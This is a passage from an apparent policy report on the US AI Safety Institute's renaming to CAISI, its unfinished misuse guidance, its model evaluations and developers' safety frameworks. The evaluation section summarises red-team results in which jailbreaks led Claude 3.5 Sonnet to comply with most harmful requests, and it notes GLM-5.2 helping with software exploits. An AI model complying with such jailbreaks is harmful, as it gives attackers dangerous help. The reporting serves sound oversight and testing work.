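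The next reported change affected the outside organisations in AISI's consortium, which sign a cooperative research and development agreement setting out the work and skills AISI expects of them. In March 2025, Wired described a new version of the agreement in an article also available from EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the expected skills, and it included a request that members prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking its provenance and labelling synthetic material. Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality, according to the trade publication B&T.

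None of this changed the text of either document. It could still affect the Profile in the long run, because NIST relied on outside contributors for much of the content, and some of the Profile's most detailed advice is on provenance and bias. If partners stop working on those subjects, NIST will have less new research to draw on when it revises the text. This would have little effect on the misuse guidance, because it is mainly about weapons and cyberattacks.

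### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He said CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure.

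This is a weak criticism of the two documents, since neither could legally limit anyone. The charge of censorship is also hard to connect with the misuse guidance, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images. It better fits the Profile's treatment of false and misleading content, but NIST staff outside the institute wrote the Profile.

The administration could have made the better argument that states can write voluntary standards into law. Lutnick came closest to this in his statement when he gave CAISI the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

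The statement gave CAISI six tasks:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess American and foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for someone to control a system);
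- coordinate testing methods and evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad, including in the setting of international standards.

The first two tasks would have suited AISI well, and the misuse guidance had already recommended closer cooperation between developers and security agencies. But that guidance has nothing comparable to the tasks on economic competition and foreign regulation, which made helping American companies compete part of the institute's mandate.

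CAISI's tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The two appendices that AISI added to the misuse guidance in January 2025 cover these same subjects, so CAISI could have finished the document within its mandate. The focus on "demonstrable" risks also had some precedent, since NIST had limited the Profile to risks that already had an empirical evidence base. It fits less well with the first objective of the misuse guidance, under which a developer estimates a model's risks before training it, when they can't yet be demonstrated.

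Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the announcement as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the day after the announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI would hold companies to national security standards while promising not to limit them by those standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described continued safety testing with more attention to the potential of commercial AI. All three were reacting to an announcement, so they are better evidence of the government's intentions than of CAISI's later work.

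### The Action Plan and three of the twelve risks

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. One of them is for NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change. Each of these subjects overlaps with one of the Profile's twelve risks:

| Subject the plan wants removed | Closest risk in the Profile | What the Profile offers on it |
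|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information integrity | About a third of all the suggested actions, including most of the work on provenance |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Harmful bias or homogenization | The most detailed test in the Profile, on how well a system performs for different groups |
| Climate change | Environmental impacts | Four actions |

The instruction names only the AI RMF, so read literally, it means NIST could leave the Profile as it is. But the Profile lists every action under an AI RMF subcategory. If NIST deleted or reworded a subcategory, the actions under it would refer to text that no longer existed.

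How much NIST has to cut also depends on what counts as a "reference". The AI RMF's executive summary mentions possible harm to "the environment, and the planet" without naming climate change. Testing whether a hiring system works equally well for men and women measures performance, so NIST could keep that test while deleting any mention of DEI. Changing only the vocabulary would make very little difference to developers, but removing whole risks would take away much of the Profile's most usable advice and leave them with the vaguer actions on weapons. None of the three subjects is central to the misuse guidance, so the instruction hardly affects it.

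NIST has been slow to act on the instruction. In March 2026, it listed a revised AI RMF among its upcoming work. In April, it proposed another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, based on the framework it was revising. In June, it stated on its framework page that version 1.0 was "being revised", and still listed the Profile with no notice of withdrawal. By August, it described the revised version as "in progress". As of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, NIST had not published a revised AI RMF or announced that it would revise or withdraw the Profile.

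The Action Plan had a less obvious effect on the misuse guidance. It gave NIST new instructions to replace those that Trump had revoked, including to build national security evaluations, study Chinese models, and publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own tests. In a slide presentation that March, NIST (2026) matched its progress to items in the plan. The slides list CAISI's publications NIST AI 800-2, on automated evaluations, 800-3, on statistical models for evaluations, and 800-4, on monitoring after deployment, but not the misuse guidance, 800-1.

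The best available explanation for why the misuse guidance is still a draft is probably that the previous administration requested it, while the later documents served the current one's plan. CAISI had the authority to finish it and was clearly able to publish guidance. There is no sign that anybody decided to abandon the draft. In 2025, according to ExecutiveGov, NIST still planned to use "Draft NIST AI 800-1" as one basis for a set of security controls for AI. In April 2026, NIST still described the 800 series as the work of the US AI Safety Institute, ten months after the institute was renamed.

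### A director, new agreements and a halt in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July. The article attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Chris Fall was leading CAISI by then. Burns's removal suggests that knowledge of frontier models wasn't enough to keep the post, but it is little evidence about CAISI's testing methods, which he had no time to change.

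Meanwhile, CAISI's access to models was growing. AISI's first testing agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, gave it access to new models before and after release, as Campus Technology reported in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). By March 2026, such agreements also provided for confidential sharing of results and waived the companies' terms of service so that CAISI's testers could try to jailbreak the models. This waiver is close to the protection Longpre and colleagues had wanted for independent researchers, but it covers only the government's testers.

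In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says they cover targeted research and testing before and after deployment. They build on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed its online description of the three agreements the same month without explanation. The removal makes the terms harder for outsiders to learn but doesn't cancel the agreements.

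NIST also relaunched the consortium that month as the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from the name. Its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said the aim was to "encourage more extraordinary AI technological innovations", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium had grown from about 200 to about 280 members, but NIST had published no records of its meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot easily compare its work before and after the relaunch. The six new task groups are some evidence of continuity. One covers chemical and biological security, and another covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, which suggests that work on bias continued after "AI fairness" was removed from the members' terms.

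In June, again according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on June 16. The halt may have begun after that assessment, ended since, or not applied to Chinese models. The last would fit the mandate, which treats foreign systems partly as competitors, but one listing isn't enough to tell.

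### The order on "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It is number 14434, according to the Russian technology report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

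The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what the field's founders had in mind when they coined "artificial intelligence". According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*, the White House also argued that the new term recognizes the technology's "immense opportunity". Hindustan Times says the change is meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

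For now, the order changes only the term, since Section 3 defines "super intelligence" as whatever the existing federal statute calls "artificial intelligence". In AI safety research, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Under the order, it also covers a hospital's software for summarizing patient records, so "SI" in a new NIST document doesn't necessarily refer to unusually powerful systems. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new statutory definition, which could eventually give the two terms different meanings.

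Section 2(b) doesn't require agencies to alter documents they have already issued, so the AI RMF and the Profile can keep their names. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017 and covered AI under its old name, still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" on September 30. But on November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine learning systems under an "SI" label, numbered SP 2400-102, outside the old "NIST AI" series. A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had applied the new term to a workshop held in May, before the order existed. A revised AI RMF or a final version of the misuse guidance would presumably have to use the new term too. Renaming the AI RMF could cause problems for any law or contract that identifies it by its current title.

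The institute became CAISSI at about the same time. The new name was in use by October, when the body helped write guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules. Its mandate barely changed. The six tasks on its page in November 2026 match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2026 text describes CAISSI as working with "NIST staff", while the 2025 text named the Information Technology Laboratory, which leads work on the AI RMF. This may only be a simplification.

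### Continued work and reduced influence

One reading of these two years, supported by a good deal of evidence, is that the technical work carried on and only the label changed. CAISI's slides from March 2026 describe tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and a task force through which it coordinates such testing with other agencies. NIST's list of recent AI news includes an evaluation of a DeepSeek model in April 2026 and joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer's two sources said that CAISI continued its testing and research as before. Its staff included Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and whose title at CAISI was still head of AI safety.

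Transformer's own reading is that CAISI kept its expertise but was "sidelined". Its main example is the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the tests had little influence. No law requires the government or the companies to listen to CAISI.

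CAISI's small budget is part of the problem. It had about $15 million for 2026, including $5 million from a two-year loan. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But CAISI may have reported flaws confidentially, as its agreements allow, so the missing credits are weaker evidence than the budget gap.

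The two readings are compatible, because one is about CAISI's work and the other is about who acts on it. The second is less certain, since it rests heavily on one publication and a few unnamed sources, and influence inside a government is hard to observe. It is also unclear how much influence the institute had to lose, since AISI had no power to block a release under the Biden Administration either. Political support for its original purpose did clearly change after January 2025, and the misuse guidance stalled even though the staff and methods to finish it remained.

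The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft bill would authorize $100 million, but it had little prospect of passing in that Congress. Writing CAISI's role into law would make it harder for a president to abolish or redirect it, though companies could still ignore its advice.

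Outsiders can also see less of the work than they could in 2024, when AISI published its draft and invited public comment. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released the text by the following month, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework may well use methods from the misuse guidance, but outsiders can't check until the White House publishes it. Developers who haven't seen it have only the unfinished 2025 draft to follow.

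## How the federal institute used the methods in its own evaluations

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which wrote the misuse guidance, also tests models itself, so we can check whether it follows its own advice. In Practices 4.1 and 4.2, the institute tells developers to get the best performance they can from a model, keep test questions out of its training data, describe each test well enough for others to reproduce it, and attack the safeguards with a capable red team.

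### Two joint tests with the UK in 2024

In late 2024, AISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute, tested two models before their release. They reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and on OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both evaluations covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet evaluation also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the UK institute did not publish its biology results.

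In most of the tests, the model acted as an agent that ran commands in an isolated environment. Staff fixed avoidable failures on a development set of tasks before running the full tests.

They gave the same tests to models that were already public, including GPT-4o and the previous version of Sonnet, to get a rough idea of what each new model added:

| Test | New Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
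|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking figures, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On its scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In MLAgentBench, the agent tries to improve a machine learning model, and a score of 100% means it matched the best human result.

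The clearest sign of progress was on Cybench, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. This gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Each score had error bars of about eight percentage points either way, wide enough for the gap to look like noise, but every model faced the same challenges and o1 solved all those that the other models did. If o1 and the best comparison model were equally good, o1 would still come out ahead on all four challenges where their results differed about one time in 16. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

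For biology, AISI used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical research. The new Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, about as well on reading tables, and significantly worse on the other three sets. Its result on sequences depended on having Python tools, so testing the model without them would have understated its ability. In the o1 evaluation, AISI rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply its own answer. Scores generally fell, probably because the listed options had helped the models eliminate wrong answers. But many of o1's mistakes were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379.

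The safeguard results were much clearer. The UK institute reused an attack it had written for the previous Sonnet, without adapting it. The new model complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public set on the first attempt, and with 97.8% in at least one of five attempts. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which limits the danger, but this one had little effect on capability. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it. The US institute also got the model to comply with most harmful requests by using variants of public jailbreaks.

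Both institutes stressed that the results did not indicate whether either model was safe to release. The scores are now mainly of historical interest. By late 2025, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench in the American institute's tests, though the settings may have differed.

### How the 2024 tests compare with Practices 4.1 and 4.2

The institutes did fairly well on elicitation. Their early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the agent to help it recover from errors and reran the full tests. Without this change, the tests would partly have measured o1's formatting. AISI's guidance also suggests fine-tuning a model to improve its score, but the institutes don't describe doing this. They used a simple agent design and spent much less than a human would have cost on the same tasks. They acknowledged that this could understate what the models could do,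 which fits the advice in Practice 4.1 to account for such gaps, but they didn't estimate the size of the gap.

Small choices in the test setup may have affected the scores a lot. The new Sonnet scored 57% on MLAgentBench in the first report, but in the second, the top score among the comparison models, including Sonnet, was 49%. AISI used the same nine tasks both times but changed the number of attempts and the limits on each attempt. Some of the drop may be random. Still, a company that had set its threshold at 50% could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

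When Sonnet matched or beat the experts on some biology questions, AISI wrote that laboratory uplift studies could better indicate real-world effects, and listed them as future work. Postponing them is understandable given the short testing period, but the published biology evaluation stopped at tests that need few resources, which Practice 4.1 treats only as a start. A developer that copied this evaluation would do less testing than AISI's own guidance recommends.

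The UK institute handled contamination better than AISI, whose main tests were public benchmarks that might already be in a model's training data. The UK institute compared Sonnet's results on its public and private hacking challenges and found slightly lower scores on the private ones. Contamination would produce that difference, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

Outsiders can't rerun private tests. AISI's guidance partly addresses this by suggesting that developers keep a representative subset of the test data in their records, and the UK institute published short descriptions of six of its tasks. The rest of the documentation covers the tools, the time limits and, for Cybench, every model's success rate on every challenge. It is detailed enough for readers to find mistakes in the reports. The summary of the o1 report puts o1's apprentice-level score at 46%, but the results section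 gives 36%. In the Sonnet report, the best comparison score on MLAgentBench is 48% in the summary and 46% in the results.

The safeguard tests were less demanding than Practice 4.2 recommends because the UK institute didn't tune its attacks on the new Sonnet. The attacks worked anyway, but if they had failed, the institutes would have learned little about whether a determined attacker could succeed. They didn't test o1's safeguards, and the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

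The institutes don't mention the misuse guidance in the general methodology section of either report. AISI may have applied lessons from these evaluations to the January 2025 draft, which came out weeks after the o1 report. That draft's stronger wording on elicitation and its new cyber appendix fit this explanation but don't prove it.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

After AISI became CAISI in June 2025, its most prominent public evaluations were of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download:

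| Model | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Published September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Published December 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested April 2026 | About eight months behind leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | Published July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |

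The evaluations' purpose was partly competitive. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the first evaluation compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's announcement of the results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". Two of the Kimi evaluation's eight capability benchmarks were about hacking, and none was about chemical or biological weapons. CAISI also measured censorship and found that Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The censorship test fits CAISI's instructions to look for foreign influence, but it falls outside the guidance's definition of misuse.

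CAISI's audience wanted American models to win, so it needed to show that it hadn't chosen the tests to suit them. In the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which Practice 4.1 doesn't ask for. According to NIST, V4 looked roughly equal to the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but did worse on some of the others in CAISI's set.

CAISI also included two tests with non-public questions, and had built one of the tests itself. This improves on AISI's reliance on public benchmarks in 2024. The results still don't show why V4 did worse. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited its model, public questions may have leaked into the training data, or the tests may measure different skills.

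The GLM-5.2 assessment's comparison with earlier models is more useful for judging misuse. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's developer can't monitor or ban people who run a downloaded copy, so the model can add risk even if Opus 4.6 could already do everything it does.

The safeguard results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. The model helped with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but it appeared harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. That resistance is of limited value because, as CAISI pointed out, people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. CAISI's point follows the advice in Practice 4.2 to consider every level of access an attacker might have.

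CAISI has also partly automated the reading of agent transcripts, which AISI's staff did by hand in 2024. In the tool NIST describes, three language models review each transcript for problems specific to the benchmark. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, justifies it and cites the relevant messages by number, and the tool combines the scores. This makes it practical to check many more transcripts, though the models could all miss the same problems.

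CAISI's web pages on Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 do not mention the misuse guidance or the Profile. The Kimi page describes its methods only briefly and refers readers to the earlier DeepSeek report, while the full GLM-5.2 assessment is 21 pages long and describes its methods in appendices. The lack of a citation is weaker evidence that the guidance went unused than it would be for a company, since the institute could use its own methods without citing the draft that described them.

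### Later documents in the AI 800 series

CAISI continued to write about testing in three later documents, NIST AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4. Each covers a subject that AISI had raised in the misuse guidance (800-1).

The first, 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation whose members include Japan, Kenya and the UK, names 800-2 as the most notable basis for its guide for third-party evaluators. The guide adds more specific advice on elicitation, a subject AISI had covered in both drafts of the misuse guidance.

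Practice 4.1 calls for developers to discuss uncertainty but includes no method for calculating it. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (document 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend analyzing benchmark scores with explicit statistical models, including generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds that a model solves a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set. An analyst can then separate the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts at the same task. AISI's error bars in 2024 combined all the variation into one figure for each model.

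CAISI's chart of overall capability in the GLM-5.2 assessment also uses odds. A 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance, because ten-to-one odds equal a probability of 10/11. This scale is easier to interpret across many benchmarks than an average of percentages.

The last document, 800-4, is about monitoring after deployment, which was the sixth objective of the misuse guidance. CAISI has therefore continued work on several parts of the unfinished draft. The shared subjects alone don't show that CAISI took text or methods from the draft, since anyone writing about AI testing would cover benchmarks and uncertainty.

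The Profile has a clearer link to a different NIST programme, ARIA, which tests complete applications instead of models alone. NIST's report on ARIA's pilot (NIST, 2025) lists the Profile among its references, but this shows only citation, the weakest degree of uptake.

### More than 40 evaluations, and who gets the credit

When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Only about half a dozen of the institute's evaluations are known to have been public by then. One was a US AISI exercise from late 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to practise working together.

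The public share may be even smaller. CAISI gave its figure while describing tests under its agreements with developers, so the count may exclude Chinese models. If it does, the two joint reports from 2024 may be the only detailed public examples from that count.

The unpublished tests could well be better than the published ones. CAISI says that developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure a dangerous ability without having to get past a refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. AISI's guidance allows developers to withhold sensitive details, so CAISI's decision to keep the results private is consistent with its own rules. But outsiders can't check how well it elicited the models' abilities or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

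CAISI released the GLM-5.2 results on July 17, so the reported June halt on publication either ended quickly or didn't cover Chinese models.

System cards are one of the few other places to look for the effects of CAISI's work. In 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* credited the American and British institutes equally with joint testing of the new Sonnet. In mid-2026, Transformer reported that two cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, credited discoveries to the UK institute but not to CAISI. This doesn't show that CAISI's contribution declined, because the 2024 credit was for taking part in testing, while Transformer counted specific discoveries. Two cards are also a small sample, and developers decide which findings to print. Still, the difference suggests that the UK institute's work is easier for outsiders to trace.

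## What developers' frameworks and system cards cite

A credit in a system card can show that the institute tested a model, but not that the developer followed the institute's guidance. Frontier safety frameworks are better evidence of that, because they set a company's rules for testing a model and acting on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and smaller companies such as Magic.

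OpenAI and xAI both mention the AI RMF in their 2026 frameworks. Neither company cites the Profile or the misuse guidance there.

### NIST citations in five documents

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own safety policy, last updated in April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties under a California law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

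xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, has a framework that took effect on June 30. Google DeepMind has no separate compliance document, as the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out. It relies on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose version 3.1 dates from April 17, 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. METR (2025) also wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, which real companies can copy.

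| Document | What it cites | Purpose | Degree of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | NIST SP 800-53 and AI updates to SP 800-218 | Computer security | Security standards cited; no mention of the AI RMF, the Profile or the misuse guidance |
| METR, sample framework, August 2025 | The EU code and METR's own survey | Main sources of the text | NIST is not among the stated sources |
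| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | The UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Footnote pointing to related work | No NIST document in that footnote |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | AI RMF | One of several standards that "informed" its approach | AI RMF cited; no mention of the Profile or the misuse guidance |
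| xAI, Frontier AI Framework, June 2026 | AI RMF and NIST SP 800-171 | AI RMF for benchmarks and safeguards; SP 800-171 for computer security | AI RMF cited; no mention of the Profile or the misuse guidance |

The companies cite NIST most precisely on computer security. OpenAI aligns its security with SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and xAI says it based its security standards on the third revision of SP 800-171. Both companies also refer to SOC 2, a type of outside audit. Security standards like these give an auditor specific controls to check, which may be why companies name them by number. The misuse guidance, by contrast, is an unfinished draft that lets developers replace any practice with their own.

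A search of xAI's framework for "800-1" finds one match, but it is the beginning of "800-171", which belongs to NIST's "SP 800" series on computer security rather than its separate "AI 800" series.

These absences are fairly good evidence that the two documents had little visible effect on OpenAI and xAI. They are much weaker evidence about the other ten developers on METR's list. A company can also use guidance without citing it, so we need to look at the frameworks' text as well as their references.

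### A citation that changes nothing

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the AI RMF once, in the introduction. OpenAI writes there that emerging standards, including the AI RMF and ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), have informed its approach. It also credits "industry best practices" and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies.

The rest of the document doesn't use NIST's structure, and none of its rules depend on the sentence about NIST. OpenAI's main steps are identifying systemic risks, analyzing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, rather than NIST's govern, map, measure and manage. METR's sample framework, which draws mainly on the EU code, has the same steps as OpenAI's. OpenAI also doesn't use distinctive terms from the Profile, such as "confabulation".

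The law, by comparison, affected which harms OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI explains that its own policy may use different definitions from those it uses for legal compliance.

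The law may also explain why OpenAI mentioned NIST. California requires large developers to disclose how they have incorporated national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, according to ML Strategies, a policy consultancy. OpenAI's introduction covers all three by mentioning the AI RMF, ISO 42001 and industry best practices. A year earlier, without this requirement, the company wrote a safety policy that didn't mention the AI RMF. This doesn't prove that the law caused the citation, but the law is a better explanation than new interest in a framework from 2023.

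Outside its safety framework, Google also links to NIST's page about the AI RMF in a transparency report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The link alone does not show that Google applied the AI RMF.

### A citation that shapes the text

xAI makes a stronger claim about NIST than OpenAI does. It says that it evaluates the AI RMF and ISO 42001 in annual reviews and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards. If so, xAI has adopted part of NIST's method. But it doesn't name a benchmark or safeguard that came from NIST, so outsiders can't check the claim, and the public evidence supports only the lowest degree of uptake.

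The same document contains a citation that did affect its content, but the source is the EU code. In August 2025, xAI (2025) discussed two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. By June 2026 it had four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- offensive hacking;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model's ability to manipulate people in ways that could cause large-scale harm.

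xAI attached a footnote to the list saying that it follows the Safety and Security chapter of the EU code. Another footnote credits the code for the terminology, at the point where xAI introduces harmful manipulation. The earlier framework did not have manipulation as a major category, and the later one added it with a citation at that passage. That is the kind of evidence that would show NIST's influence if a company had revised its framework to match the misuse guidance.

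The EU code clearly changed xAI's categories, which is the second degree of uptake, but xAI's framework provides much less evidence that the code changed how the company tests for manipulation. The framework has a subsection on tests and safeguards for each of the first three risks but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI is at a similar stage. It lists manipulation as a systemic risk but calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it.

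### Text that xAI shares with OpenAI

xAI's framework also closely resembles OpenAI's, which came out a month earlier. At least five sentences are the same or nearly the same, on subjects that include residual risk, safety mitigations and internal governance. Both companies write, for example, that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. xAI doesn't list any tiers, so a reader of its framework can't tell what the company reviews.

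The simplest explanation is that xAI reused OpenAI's text, although both companies could have worked from a source that isn't public. xAI doesn't credit OpenAI in either case. Counting citations can therefore miss a strong influence, and it might also miss NIST's. However, the three OpenAI and xAI documents from 2025 and 2026 have no comparable overlap with the distinctive parts of the Profile or the misuse guidance, such as the Profile's twelve risks or the guidance's seven objectives.

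### What independent evaluators use

Organisations that assess developers have also relied mostly on other sources. METR's sample framework draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of companies' policies. METR didn't name the misuse guidance as a source, although AISI had cited METR's research in it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria follow a scheme by Campos and colleagues and adapt risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It defines such standards as documents developed by expert consensus, approved by a recognized body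 and reviewed every few years, which would exclude an unfinished draft by a government agency.

The clearest example of evaluators using the institute's work is still the NAAIMES guide for third-party testing. The guide draws on the later NIST AI 800-2, so it is not evidence that evaluators use the misuse guidance to judge companies.

### Did NIST influence the leaders, or record what they did?

Leading developers often say where their ideas came from. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI introduced two internal reports, one on a model's capabilities and the other on its safeguards, and noted that they parallel Anthropic's policy. It also set five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A footnote credits Meta's framework with partly informing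 these criteria. OpenAI is evidently willing to credit competitors for specific ideas, so the fact that it doesn't mention the misuse guidance is more informative than it would be in a document with no such credits.

The dates leave some room for influence. AISI published its second draft in January 2025, and OpenAI revised its policy three months later. We can compare the two on four subjects:

**Elicitation.** After AISI strengthened its advice in January, OpenAI added detail in April on measuring the full capability an attacker could extract. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, uses the best scaffolds available, and says testers should consider fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. This closely matches AISI's advice, but METR had also published advice on elicitation in 2024, and OpenAI doesn't say where its changes came from.

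AISI and OpenAI both emphasize marginal risk, the risk a model adds, but they measure it differently. AISI includes existing AI models among the tools a developer should compare against. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model with tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the comparison captures the total of many small increases in risk, which AISI's approach can miss as newer models join the baseline.

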